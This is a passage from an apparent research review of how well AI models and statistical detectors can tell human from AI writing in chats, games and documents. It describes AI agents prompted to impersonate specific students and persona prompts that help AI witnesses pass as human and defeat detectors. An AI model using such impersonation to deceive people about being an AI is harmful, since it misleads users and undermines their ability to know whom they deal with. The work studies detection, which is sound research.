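Neither experiment directly tested whether being free to ask questions helps, because neither compared the same models with and without that freedom. The scores are still discouraging, since the seven interrogators could ask whatever they liked and their balanced accuracy was almost certainly no better than 51% or 52%.

Part of the explanation may be that a transcript contains someone else's questions. Hager and colleagues point out that the people in their transcripts often questioned witnesses adversarially, so the conversations may contain more clues than ordinary ones do. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 could read the answers to those questions. An interrogator has to think of its own, and being free to choose them helps little if it asks about feelings and memories, which an AI witness can easily answer.

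The seven models asked an average of 7.2 questions per test, out of a possible ten. Some conversations may have ended early for reasons other than the model's choice, such as a person giving up. If the models did choose to stop, they were usually ready to answer before they had used all their questions, and in the tests with AI witnesses their answer was nearly always wrong.

More questions might not have improved accuracy much. When Hager and colleagues grouped their transcripts by length, accuracy didn't rise steadily with the number of turns. It ranged across the groups from 59% to 86% for Opus 4.6 and from 72% to 88% for GPT-5.5. This is only weak evidence, because there were few very long conversations and the groups may have differed in which AIs they contained. But it doesn't support the idea that a judge will eventually answer correctly if the conversation is long enough.

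In a proper test, one copy of a model would question the witnesses and a fresh copy would read the transcripts. If the reader did as well as the interrogator, asking the questions would have given no advantage over reading the transcripts. Having people judge the same transcripts could then show whether the questions had drawn out any useful evidence.

It would also help to run the test on stronger models, because the poor results above may be out of date for the best current ones, as GPT-4's transcript scores were. Hager and colleagues listed interactive inverted tests as future work in June 2026, and no such test seems to have reported a score for Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5, though *Bot or Not?* doesn't name its two models. Other recent experiments are similar. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), a model can question its partner for as long as it needs, but it has to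 decide whether the partner is the same model as itself. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) has humans and AIs judge one another, but in groups.

### Where a human default could come from

A judge may answer "human" because it began the conversation nearly certain of it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much this matters:

odds of human afterwards = odds of human beforehand × P(conversation | human) / P(conversation | AI).

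The last part compares how probable the conversation would be with a human and with an AI. An interrogator that assumes nine out of ten partners are human starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a human, so it will answer "AI" only if the conversation would be more than nine times as probable with an AI as with a human. An interrogator that starts from even odds will answer "AI" if the conversation would be even slightly more probable with an AI.

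High starting odds of a human make sense for a chatbot whose users are nearly all people, but they are misleading in an experiment with many AI witnesses. Experimenters could easily test this explanation by telling the interrogator the true proportion of humans. But starting odds can't fully explain the results. Rathi and colleagues didn't tell GPT-4 the proportion either, and it showed no human default. Starting odds also raise the figures for people and AIs alike, so something in the conversations must have led the seven models to rate AIs higher.

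Judging one witness at a time also lets a judge default to the same verdict for every witness, which a forced choice between a human and an AI would prevent. A forced choice might help the AIs in the Lancaster pilot if they were even slightly more confident about their human partners than about their AI partners. The pilot collects confidence ratings, so its final results may show whether they were. A forced choice would probably not help the seven models, because on average they found the AIs more human than the humans.

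The wording of the question could matter too. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4 did much better when asked to identify the AI's answer than when asked to identify the human's. An interrogator that has to estimate how likely its partner is to be human may look for signs of humanity, and a well-prompted AI gives many of them. No results are reported from either interactive experiment for models asked to estimate how likely their partner is to be an AI.

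The Lancaster design has its own complication because its AI judges were also pretending to be people on a dating app. Dating app users normally assume a match is a real person, and a model still in character when it judged its partner might have done the same, though the opening question about telling humans from AIs should have reminded it that its partner could be an AI. The interrogators in the seven-model study also nearly always took AIs for people, and role-play can't explain that result if they only had to question and judge.

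Not every model defaults to "human", however. Several of the models that judged spoken dialogues in *Human or Machine?* did, but SeaLLMs-Audio called most of the dialogues machine. The best judge there, at 63%, was Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven interrogators that caught almost no AIs by text. The voices may have given it clues that text lacks, and the machines it heard were different, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that the default depends on the task as well as the model.

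*When machines judge humanness* concludes that conversational screening by AI isn't yet good enough to guarantee whether the other party is a human or an AI. It suggests longer and multimodal tests, better prompts for the interrogators, and mixed committees of humans and AIs. Longer tests look the least promising, because the interrogators didn't use all the questions they had. Better prompts could state the odds and steer the model towards questions with answers it can check. Adding people to a committee might help, but if the AI members answer "human" every time, the people will have to do all the detecting.

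## Mixed groups in which models vote on who is human

The judges discussed so far each assessed one witness or one pair. In a group chat, a judge can compare how several participants react to the same remarks, and comparison may be what helped GPT-4 when it read 50 transcripts in a row. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* describes a March 2026 experiment in which 17 people and 19 AI agents chatted in groups of four and then judged which of the others were human. The reported accuracy was 0.721 for the people and 0.469 for the AIs, but how to interpret these figures depends on how the researchers counted.

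### Four guests to a room

The experiment, called TuringHotel, ran on an online platform where people and AI agents can join the same chats. People took part from their own phones and laptops. A manager program put guests into rooms of four as they became available and replaced their names with A, B, C and D. The guests talked for three minutes about anything they liked, in any order, without being told how many of the others were human. The manager then asked all four guests, both humans and AIs, to name the humans, and sent them back to the hall to wait for another room.

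The agents ran on four open models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and Dolphin3.0, a variant of Meta's Llama 3.1. These models have between about 7 and 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the leading commercial models. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5 would do in the same rooms.

The agents' prompts didn't mention the hotel or ask the model to pass for a person, so the agents learned about the test only from the manager. One prompt told the model that it was an AI assistant and added "You are lazy." Another asked for empathy, and a third described a 62-year-old librarian who writes formally and never uses emojis. The researchers wanted to show that general-purpose agents could join without special preparation, and to avoid giving them an artificial advantage.

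### What 0.469 measures

The researchers write that an answer counted as correct only if it named every human in the room and nobody else. A judge has three other guests to classify, so there are eight possible answers, and flipping a coin for each guest would get the whole room right 12.5% of the time. If answers were scored this way, 46.9% would be nearly four times the chance rate.

However, the researchers almost certainly scored the judgement of each guest separately. They report accuracy by the model behind the agent being judged, and people scored from 0.641 against Qwen2.5-14B to 0.741 against gpt-oss-20b. An all-or-nothing answer covers three guests, who may be running on different models, so it can't count towards a single model's score. The chart of overall accuracy also describes the task as labelling participants "AI vs. human", which is a judgement about one guest at a time.

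The all-or-nothing reading also conflicts with the researchers' description of the AIs as poor judges that often took other AIs for humans. To get 46.9% of whole rooms right, a judge whose errors were independent would have to identify about 78% of individual guests correctly, and it would be odd to call a judge that accurate poor.

If the figures count individual judgements, random guessing would score 50%, and the AIs' 46.9% is slightly worse than that. This is the better reading of the figures, although 46.9% would be impressive under the other scoring rule, where random guessing would score 12.5%.

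Humans and AIs weren't equally common among the guests, so even 50% isn't quite the right comparison. The people's other scores show how uneven the split was. Their precision was 0.500, meaning that half of the guests they called human were human, and their recall was 0.658, meaning that they found 65.8% of the humans. They therefore wrongly called one AI human for every human they found. Adding the humans they missed makes the total number of errors equal to the number of humans. Their error rate was 27.9%, so about 28% of the guests they judged must have been human and 72% AI.

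A person who called every guest an AI would therefore also have scored about 0.721. The people still did better than chance, recognising 65.8% of the humans and, by the same arithmetic, about 74.5% of the AIs, for a balanced accuracy of 70%. This calculation assumes that the researchers pooled all the judgements instead of averaging each person's scores. One of their captions contradicts their discussion of the results by treating AIs, not humans, as the group to be found, but switching the two labels leaves the balanced accuracy at 70%.

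The AIs' accuracy of 46.9% is harder to convert to balanced accuracy, because different results could produce it. If the AIs had judged the same mix of guests as the humans did, a model that always answered "human" would have been right only 28% of the time, so the AIs must have recognised some other AIs. They could have reached 46.9% by recognising every human and 26% of the AIs, which gives a balanced accuracy of 63%, or by recognising half the humans and 46% of the AIs, which gives 48%. The mix was also slightly different, because an AI in a mixed room has one more human to judge than a human does.

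So an accuracy of 0.469 doesn't prove that the AIs were unable to tell humans from AIs. It fits the reported finding that they used the label "human" too often, as did the models that questioned witnesses one to one. The small models may have defaulted to "human" while also having a weak ability to spot AIs, and a single accuracy figure can't separate the two effects.

### Clues in the chat

The length and frequency of messages in these rooms gave the AIs plenty of evidence about who was human. Humans wrote 5.3 words per message on average, while the AIs' messages were more than three times as long. In most rooms the AIs also sent between 60% and 95% of the messages, although the software made each agent wait before replying. After adjusting for the number of participants, the estimated ratio was roughly 3.5 AI messages for every human one.

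Humans made about twice as many spelling errors as the models. The researchers expanded common abbreviations and excluded frequent slang before running a spelling checker, so the difference reflects actual mistakes more than texting style.

Spelling may have mattered more to the human judges than length did. Qwen2.5-14B made the most spelling errors of the four models, nearly as many as people, and was the hardest to identify. gpt-oss-20b made the fewest and was the easiest. Dolphin's messages were about twice as long as the other models', yet it wasn't the easiest to identify. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and each model had its own prompts. Dolphin's long messages, for example, may be partly due to the prompt about the librarian, which asked for "richly contextual" writing and well-structured summaries.

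The AIs could compare guests side by side in the rooms, but this evidently wasn't enough for models of this size to tell who was human. Their accuracy was also about the same whichever model they were judging, so unlike the people, they had no particular difficulty with Qwen2.5-14B. This suggests that spelling had little effect on their judgments, although they may also have simply labeled most guests human.

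The people also had an advantage, because 13 of the 17 worked or studied in computing. Those 13 averaged 0.728. Other backgrounds had only one or two people each, so the experiment can't show how well people with less experience of AI would do.

### Games with impostors in them

In *Detecting AI Impostors*, Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026) had middle-school students play DoppelBot, a chat game in which each student has an AI double that claims to be them. Three students typically play against three doubles, all under code names such as Rabbit or Tiger. The students chat for 100 seconds, then vote for a player they think is an AI, and a majority vote removes that player. They play three rounds and win if they remove all the doubles.

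The doubles ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each time a message appeared, the model decided whether to reply. If so, it drafted an answer from the student's name, hobby and other details, then rewrote the draft in the style of that student's earlier messages. The draft "No, I am the real Carlos" might come out as "nah fam its me fr fr". On the second day, the doubles also had answers from a worksheet about the students' slang and favourite topics.

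The students' votes went to AIs 79.3% of the time on the first day and 86.7% on the second. The improvement was only marginally significant (p = 0.10), but it came while the doubles were becoming more like the students they copied. Many students stopped relying on style and began asking about things the doubles couldn't know, such as the colour of the wall or someone's full surname. The share of classified messages that exploited gaps in the doubles' knowledge rose from 3.0% to 15.4%.

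In a separate benchmark, Schumacher and colleagues gave the chats to GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the newer Qwen3.5-27B. GPT-4o-mini had also written the doubles' messages. Each model read the rules and the conversation up to the end of the first, second or third round, then had to say whether the player behind a particular code name was human or AI. Some prompts also included worked examples.

The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall:

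F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A high F1 needs both. The table gives each model's score, with two simple strategies for comparison.

| Judge | Examples in the prompt | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 0.684 | 0.623 | 0.658 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 0.620 | 0.642 | 0.609 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 0.606 | 0.638 | 0.621 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 0.576 | 0.595 | 0.582 |
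| Qwen3.5-27B | No | 0.612 | 0.591 | 0.647 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Yes | 0.661 | 0.595 | 0.620 |
| Random guessing | – | 0.477 | 0.506 | 0.503 |
| Always "human" | – | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0.651 |

All 18 model scores are above random guessing, but only three beat the strategy of answering "human" every time. That strategy has perfect recall, and its precision is the share of players who are human. Its score of 0.651 means that about 48% of players were human, close to the half expected when each student has one double.

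Schumacher and colleagues conclude that the models did better than chance. That's true if chance means a fair coin, but a judge can raise its F1 without reading anything, just by saying "human" more often. A judge that said "human" at random 87% of the time would score about 0.62, the average of the 18 model scores. So would a judge that favored neither answer and was right about 63% of the time. We can't tell from the table which kind of judge the models were.

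The same problem affects the researchers' suggestion that the models often defaulted to "human". They may have, but scoring close to the always-human strategy isn't evidence that a model used it. We would need the pass rates of the students and the doubles to tell. If the models did lean towards "human", it wasn't because they assumed that AIs were rare, since they were told in the prompt that three of the six players were AIs.

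GPT-4o-mini's 0.684 is the best evidence that any of the models could use the text, since a judge that ignored it would be expected to score at most 0.651. But the message counts imply about 25 games, or roughly 150 players, and luck could easily produce a lead that small in a sample that size. The score is also the highest of 18, which makes luck a more likely explanation.

The models' average score didn't improve with more conversation. It was 0.627 after the first round, 0.614 after the second and 0.623 after the third. The students did become more likely to identify an AI as a game went on, according to a statistical model that allowed for differences between players.

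The worked examples made Llama-3.1-8B worse in every round and had mixed effects on the other two models. This may be because the examples taught the judges to associate slang with humans, while the doubles in the real games had been built to copy the students' slang. In one example, a player who writes "yo im Alex M" is human, and the explanation mentions casual syntax and slang. In the other, the player who answers "Greetings, I am Alex M as well" is an AI. The casual persona called Dragon had benefited from the same association in GPT-4.

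### How far behind the students were the models?

Schumacher and colleagues compare the models' F1 scores with the students' 86.7%, which that passage also calls an F1 score but is actually the share of student votes that went to AIs. The students also had an easier task. A model had to classify every player, while a student only had to name one AI per round. At the start of a game, three of a student's five possible targets were AIs, so a random vote would be right 60% of the time. Each student also knew that anyone else claiming to be them was an AI, and could vote for that player without assessing the others.

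A better comparison is with two of the researchers, who read the completed transcripts and settled their disagreements together. Their accuracy was 91.9% for the first day and 92.3% for the second. Like the models, they couldn't question anyone, but they had no time limit and had seen the game before. The transcripts apparently contained enough evidence for people with that experience to identify most of the doubles.

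Message length was one of the clues, and as in TuringHotel, the AIs wrote the longer messages. The doubles' messages averaged about 33 characters and the students' fewer than nine, though a prompt asking for shorter replies might remove this difference. The students sent nearly twice as many messages as the doubles, probably because the doubles could decide to stay silent. In TuringHotel the AIs had sent more, so a judge who relied on that pattern would have suspected the wrong players here.

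Other clues depended on knowing the students. One student noticed that a double kept saying "fam", which nobody there had said for years. A model that reads only the transcript might take the same word as a sign of youth. The students sometimes misjudged style too, and some voted out classmates whose spelling and grammar looked too good.

The gap between these models and people is probably real, given how well the two researchers did, but its size is uncertain. A fairer test would ask a model to pick the one player it most suspects, as the students did, or to decide which of two players claiming the same name is the real one. It would also include stronger models, since GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B were small even when they came out in 2024, and the best recent models have done much better with transcripts from other Turing tests.

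### One human in a train compartment

A popular video from 2024 might lead viewers to expect models to do better in groups. In it, Aristotle, Mozart, Leonardo da Vinci, Cleopatra and Genghis Khan sit in a virtual train compartment. Boing Boing's *There's a human among these famous AI characters* (2024) recounts that the conductor tells them only four of them are AIs, and that they question one another to find the human.

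Tore Knabe, the virtual-reality developer who made the video, played Genghis Khan. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro played the other characters, according to Live Science's *'Reverse Turing test' asks AI agents to spot a human imposter*. When asked about the true measure of a leader's strength, Knabe answered with a line from *Conan the Barbarian* about crushing one's enemies. Three of the four models voted for him as the human, on the grounds that his answer lacked the nuance and strategic thinking they expected of an AI.

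Software turned Knabe's speech into text before the models received it, so they couldn't have noticed his accent or hesitations. He scripted the beginning and end of the dialogue, but the models wrote the questions, answers and votes in between. The video is a single uncut recording.

Even so, this is only one episode. If each model had voted at random for one of the four other passengers, at least three would have chosen Knabe about 5% of the time. That would be mildly impressive if the models voted independently and this was the only attempt. But someone who recorded 14 attempts would have a better-than-even chance of at least one such result by luck. There is no evidence that Knabe did this, but Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told Live Science that he wondered how much of the video was staged and whether the result was cherry-picked.

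The votes in *A Reverse Turing Test* (Knabe and Harth, 2025) probably weren't independent either. Each model's prompt contained the whole conversation up to that point, so a model that voted late could see the earlier votes and follow them. In TuringHotel, by contrast, the guests sent their answers to the manager after the conversation had ended.

The task was also much easier than the one in TuringHotel. The models knew that exactly one passenger was human, so they couldn't call everyone human and only had to find the odd one out. Four of the characters gave wordy speeches, while the fifth, Knabe, quoted an action film. He was trying to pass as an AI and did it badly. A model can notice that one speaker is unlike the others without knowing how humans usually write.

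Knabe and Harth present the work as an art installation and give no success rate. They were rebuilding it so that visitors could play through the whole scene. To find out whether the models recognise people or just vote for whoever stands out, they could record every vote, keep the votes secret until all the models have answered, and sometimes run the scene with no human in the compartment.

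## Prompted models compared with statistical detectors

When a model can't tell a person from an AI, the text may contain too little evidence, or the model may be failing to use the evidence that is there. A different kind of judge can help separate these explanations. Rathi and colleagues ran a much smaller language model over the 500 Turing-test transcripts on which GPT-4 had scored 36.4%. Using only the probabilities this model assigned to the witnesses' words, they classified up to 69% of the witnesses correctly. So the transcripts did contain evidence that GPT-4 could have used.

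### Mean log-likelihood

As a language model writes, it gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and picks one. Researchers can also run it over a finished text and record the probability it gave each token just before reaching it. The mean log-likelihood is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities:

*L* = (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i* given everything before it. *L* is negative, and the more predictable the text, the closer *L* is to zero. Models tend to choose probable words, so AI text usually has a higher *L* than human text.

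Suppose an interrogator asks two witnesses about their favourite food. The table shows their replies with invented probabilities, counting each word as one token.

| Reply | Probability of each word | *L* |
|---|---|---|
| "I really love pizza" | 0.20, 0.05, 0.25, 0.10 | −2.07 |
| "nah soup forever lol" | 0.002, 0.0005, 0.001, 0.02 | −6.16 |

The detector needs a threshold to turn these scores into classifications. Rathi and colleagues used −5.12, which would label the first witness an AI and the second a human.

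The example also shows how the method can fail. Many people would write "I really love pizza", and a model prompted with a casual persona could write "nah soup forever lol".

### Curvature

Curvature deals with part of this problem by comparing a text with slightly altered copies of itself. A second model replaces a few words, the detector calculates *L* for each copy, and then

curvature = *L* of the original − average *L* of the altered copies.

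If a model chose the words because they were probable, most replacements will make the text less probable, and the curvature will be high. People choose words for other reasons, so a replacement may well make their text more probable. The term "curvature" comes from picturing probability as a landscape in which AI text sits near the top of a hill, where most steps lead down.

Here are the same two replies with two altered copies each, again with invented scores.

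| Original | *L* | Altered copies | *L* of the copies | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I really love pizza" | −2.07 | "I really adore pizza", "I really love pasta" | −2.90, −3.30 | +1.03 |
| "nah soup forever lol" | −6.16 | "nah soup please lol", "nah soup always lol" | −4.90, −5.30 | −1.06 |

An unusual topic lowers the probability of both the original and the copies, so it affects curvature less than it affects *L*. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026) describes another detector, Binoculars, which compares the scores that two related language models give the same text.

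### What the detectors found in the transcripts

Rathi and colleagues calculated both scores with OPT-125m, a small open model from Meta. For curvature, a second model, T5-3b, made five altered versions of each witness message, changing about 2% of the text, or at least one place, each time. They chose the thresholds that best separated humans from AIs, −5.12 for mean log-likelihood and −0.88 for curvature. Under the definition above, the negative curvature threshold means that even borderline messages became more probable when T5-3b altered them. That makes sense for hasty chats, where an alteration may replace a typo with an ordinary word.

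Mean log-likelihood classified 62% of the witnesses correctly, and curvature classified 69% correctly. The sample contained equal numbers of humans and AIs, so these figures are also balanced accuracies. Curvature was more accurate than the original interrogators, who were right 64.8% of the time even though they could ask the questions.

The likelihood detector identified Dragon, the casual GPT-4 witness, as an AI in only 47.2% of transcripts, because Dragon's messages were about as improbable as people's. GPT-4 as a judge did worse, at 29.1%. Average curvature was higher for every type of AI witness, including Dragon, than for people, but it varied so much between individual witnesses that nearly a third of the verdicts based on it were wrong.

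The researchers chose the thresholds on the same 500 transcripts they used to measure accuracy, which inflates the detectors' measured accuracy. The effect is probably small, because they adjusted only one number per detector. With 250 humans and 250 AIs, an uninformative score would average about 54% accuracy at its best threshold and exceed 56% only about one time in twenty. Both detectors scored well above that. New transcripts would still be a better test, especially with different AI witnesses.

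The comparison with GPT-4 is less fair, because the detectors benefited from the correct answers and GPT-4 didn't. With all its verdicts reversed, GPT-4 would have scored 63.6%, slightly above likelihood and about five points below curvature. Its verdicts therefore contained nearly as much information about the witnesses as the statistical scores did, but GPT-4 had no way to determine which answer its evidence supported.

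### ChatGPT and GPT-4 as judges of news articles

Chat models did badly in early tests on standalone text too. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2023) tested whether ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 could tell if a news article was written by an AI or a human. The human articles came from CNN and the *Washington Post*, and the AI articles came from TuringBench, a collection of text by 19 older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. ChatGPT also wrote about 2,000 new articles for the study from real headlines.

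| Articles | ChatGPT's verdicts | GPT-4's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Human articles in TuringBench | About 4% called AI | Over 95% called AI |
| Articles by the 19 older models | Under half recognised for most models | 97–100% recognised |
| Articles by ChatGPT | 2 of 2,000 recognised | About 38% recognised |

ChatGPT tended to label articles as human-written, but it answered "unsure" for many, including nearly half of those it had written. GPT-4 almost always chose between the two labels. It labelled nearly every text in TuringBench as AI-written, and its balanced accuracy there was at most about 52%.

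GPT-4 didn't behave like this with other human writing. It was almost always right about *New York Times* articles and film reviews, and did very well on tweets. Bhattacharjee and Liu suggest that it reacted to noise in TuringBench's human articles, which tend to contain extra characters left over from data collection. If so, its verdicts on those articles depended on how the data had been cleaned. Similar noise may also partly explain its high score on the older models' articles.

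The cleaner texts give a better idea of GPT-4's ability. It correctly classified nearly all the *New York Times* articles and 38% of ChatGPT's, for a balanced accuracy of around 69%. This figure is rough because the two sets of articles came from different newspapers. Nearly all the errors were AI articles that GPT-4 called human, whereas on another set of texts in the same study it leaned heavily towards "AI".

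At least some of ChatGPT's errors also depended on the wording of the question. When Bhattacharjee and Liu gave it a list of three permitted answers, it misclassified texts that it had classified correctly when they asked a simpler question. They went back to the simpler question.

### Newer models and trained detectors

*Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) compared several kinds of detector on answers that people, ChatGPT or the open model Mistral-7B had written to questions. It matched human and AI answers to within 20% of each other in word count, which removed the length clue that had confused GPT-4 in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

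Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can't show whether a judge leans towards one answer.

| Type of detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Small models trained on labelled examples of the same kind | 0.994 or more |
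| Perplexity, with the direction corrected | About 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini, asked directly | 0.909 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat, asked to reason first | 0.898 |

Asking GPT-4o-mini worked about as well as measuring probabilities, though the GPT-4o-mini figure is for Mistral-7B's answers. Baidya and colleagues also say the results for prompted models are strongly confounded by the relationship between the model that judges and the one that wrote the text.

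The perplexity detectors had to be corrected because they initially treated high perplexity as a sign of AI, but the AI answers had lower perplexity than the human ones. Perplexity converts mean log-likelihood into a measure of surprise, so predictable text has low perplexity. Reversing a score turns an AUROC of 0.09 into 0.91, so before the correction the detectors had ranked about nine in ten pairs of human and AI answers in the wrong order. A statistical detector can evidently make the same mistake that GPT-4 made with the transcripts.

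The best current models do much better when asked. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested models on documents in which a person or an AI could have supplied the ideas, the prose or both. The table shows how often each model was right on a sample of 860 documents.

| Model | Who wrote the prose | Whose ideas | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 55% | 54% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 75% | 80% | 59% |
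| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 94% | 97% | About 91% |

Flipping a coin for each question would get both right 25% of the time, so GPT-4o was close to guessing. The preprint reports that current frontier models get both right 91% of the time.

The models seem to have made most of their errors on AI writing. *Frontier models need only one text* reports that language models have a near-zero false-positive rate (the share of human texts they call AI), based on 9,687 English documents that the researchers were confident people had written. If the rate was also near zero in the smaller sample, nearly all the mistakes about prose came from calling AI prose human. GPT-4o must then have missed at least 45% of the AI prose, however much of it there was. Fable 5.2 would have missed about 12% if half the documents contained AI prose.

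Some of those misses are forgivable, because the researchers counted as AI prose any human text that a language model had edited, however lightly. In one of their sources, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. A judge that called such a text human would be marked wrong, even though a person had written about 98% of the words.

According to the same preprint, the leading commercial models now match detectors trained specifically for this task, while open models lag well behind. Trained detectors set a high standard. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero each correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 texts by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. With samples of this size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5% for each kind of text. The human texts also came from a public benchmark that the companies may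 have used in training. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) reports per-token accuracy of up to 99.6% on text from 21 language models.

In Baidya and colleagues' tests, all the small trained models lost accuracy on kinds of text different from what they were trained on, and no detector of any type reliably handled both new subjects and new AI models.

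### The Kreiman lab's AI judges

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a preprint from a project led by Gabriel Kreiman's laboratory at Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard Medical School, compares human and AI judges on much shorter texts. The 2025 version, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. The work dates back to 2022, and an earlier version by Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues reports 25,650 tests and 1,126 human judges. Both versions give the same scores for the main language tasks.

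Three of the six tasks used language. The judges saw an image caption, a one-word association with a cue word, or a conversation of up to 24 messages. They had to decide whether each answer or speaker was human or AI, and half the answers were human.

Most of the AI judges were support vector machines rather than chat models. A support vector machine is a simple program that learns a boundary between two classes from labelled examples. A language model first turned each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the support vector machine learned to separate the embeddings of human texts from those of AI texts. The researchers always tested it on examples left out of its training.

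| Task | Judge | Human answers recognised | AI answers recognised | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | People | 67% | 46% | 56.5% |
| Captions | Classifier | 72% | 83% | 77.5% |
| Word associations | People | 58% | 47% | 52.5% |
| Word associations | Classifier | 97% | 91% | 94% |
| Conversations | People | 66% | 47% | 56.5% |
| Conversations | Classifier | 65% | 67% | 66% |

The classifiers beat people on all three tasks, mostly because they were better at recognising AIs. In conversations, that was their only advantage. The conversation result is striking because the classifier saw one sentence at a time, while people read the whole exchange or a long part of it. The classifiers also did better than people on two of the three vision tasks, but people were better at telling whether a human or a program had named the main colour of an image.

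People and classifiers also differed in which AIs they found hard to recognise. In conversations between AIs, people called Meta's chatbot BlenderBot human 67% of the time, more often than they called the speakers human in conversations between people. The classifier recognised BlenderBot more easily than any other model. It detected something in BlenderBot's individual sentences that people reading for sense missed.

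However, the classifiers had trained on thousands of labelled answers, and most of the people had trained on none. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared them after giving both feedback on the same small number of examples, 40 for captions and word associations and 16 for conversations. People then did better on captions, the classifier still did better on word associations, and the two were about equal on conversations. In another test, on AIs absent from their training, the classifiers still beat people on captions and word associations but did slightly worse on conversations.

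Simple AI classifiers outperform people when they are trained on plenty of labelled text from the models they will be tested on. In conversations, the most relevant case here, this advantage disappeared when the classifier had as little training as people or was tested on an unfamiliar AI.

The researchers also tested ChatGPT without training it for the task. It scored nearly ten points below people on captions and slightly above them on word associations. It did poorly on conversations until the prompt included one conversation with the correct answers. It then recognised 59% of the humans and 56% of the AIs, for a balanced accuracy of 57.5%, about the same as people's.

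ChatGPT may have improved without learning what AIs sound like. The example in the prompt had one human speaker and one AI, so ChatGPT may have assumed that every conversation did. A judge that assumed this would be right about exactly one speaker when both were human or both were AIs, and in a mixed conversation would only have to decide which was which. This fits ChatGPT's results, which were close to chance when the speakers were of the same kind and better than the classifier's when they were different. Adding an example with two humans and another with two AIs would test this explanation.

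### From evidence in a text to a judgement in conversation

A successful detector shows that a text contains evidence, but a chat model may still be unable to use it. GPT-4 is much larger than OPT-125m, so a lack of size can't explain its poor score on the transcripts. A chat model calculates probabilities as it processes its partner's words, much as OPT-125m did, but answering "human or AI?" is a separate task. An ordinary prompt contains neither an instruction to average those probabilities nor the resulting average, so whether the model's answer reflects them depends on what it learned in training.

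Even a model that could calculate the score would need a threshold. The value of −5.12 suited one small model and one set of five-minute chats, and it would be wrong for news articles, which are far more predictable than casual chat. Rathi and colleagues found it using labels that showed whether each of 500 witnesses was human or AI. A model in a live conversation would instead have to rely on a threshold it had learned in training.

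The newest models seem to have acquired some ability to tell AI prose from human prose, at least in documents. Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time without a separate detector, which makes it hard to argue that asking a model is hopeless. The earlier failures depended on the model and partly on the question.

Conversation is even harder, partly because each message is so short. The people in TuringHotel wrote about five words per message. Chance variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of words, so the mean log-likelihood of a five-word message varies roughly ten times as much as that of a 500-word article. A longer chat helps, but people's writing can vary widely and a persona prompt can change how an AI writes. Such prompts brought even Opus 4.6 close to chance on transcripts, so a high score on documents doesn't reliably predict how well a model will identify a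 witness that is trying to pass for human.

Researchers also asked all these judges directly whether they were seeing a human's writing or an AI's. A model that can identify an AI's writing when asked may never consider whether its partner is an AI while negotiating a price or answering a post. To test this, researchers would have to omit the question and see whether the model treats human and AI partners differently.

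## Models asked whether their partner is the same model

A model that can't tell whether its partner is a human or an AI might still recognise a copy of itself. Mitropolsky and colleagues (2026) tested this with live questioning in *The Generalized Turing Test*, which also circulates as *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*. An interrogator model questions a witness, which is equally likely to be a fresh copy of the interrogator or a different model imitating it. The interrogator can send up to 40 messages before it answers 1 for "same model" or 0 for "different model".

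The researchers propose the game as a way to compare intelligence, on the theory that if one model can convince a second that they are the same model, the first must have at least the abilities the second can check. The game is relevant here because it uses recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, as interrogators and tests whether they can recognize the same model, a narrower category than "AI".

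The imitator's prompt names the model it must impersonate and warns that the interrogator is trying to catch it. The interrogator's prompt asks only whether "another agent" is the same type of model, and does not mention imitators or the odds.

### The distinguishing advantage

The interrogator's success rate *p* is its balanced accuracy, with "same model" in place of "human". Its distinguishing advantage *d* is whatever it achieves beyond guessing:

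*d* = *p* − ½.

Suppose an interrogator talks to ten copies of itself and ten imitators. It accepts nine of the copies and rejects six of the imitators. Then *p* = ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.75, and *d* = 0.25, out of a maximum of 0.5.

The experiment had ten conversations for each combination of imitator and interrogator, and ten between each model and its own copy. The researchers put the standard error of *d* for a single pair at up to 0.11, so even the 0.25 in the example would be only a little over two standard errors from zero. The averages for each model are more reliable.

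### Nine models in both roles

The table shows how often each model was right as an interrogator, averaged over the eight possible imitators, and how often the other eight models mistook it for a copy of themselves. The last column comes from a second round of games, in which the imitator could question a copy of its target beforehand.

| Model | Right as interrogator | Accepted as imitator | Accepted after questioning its target |
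|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 75% | 79% |
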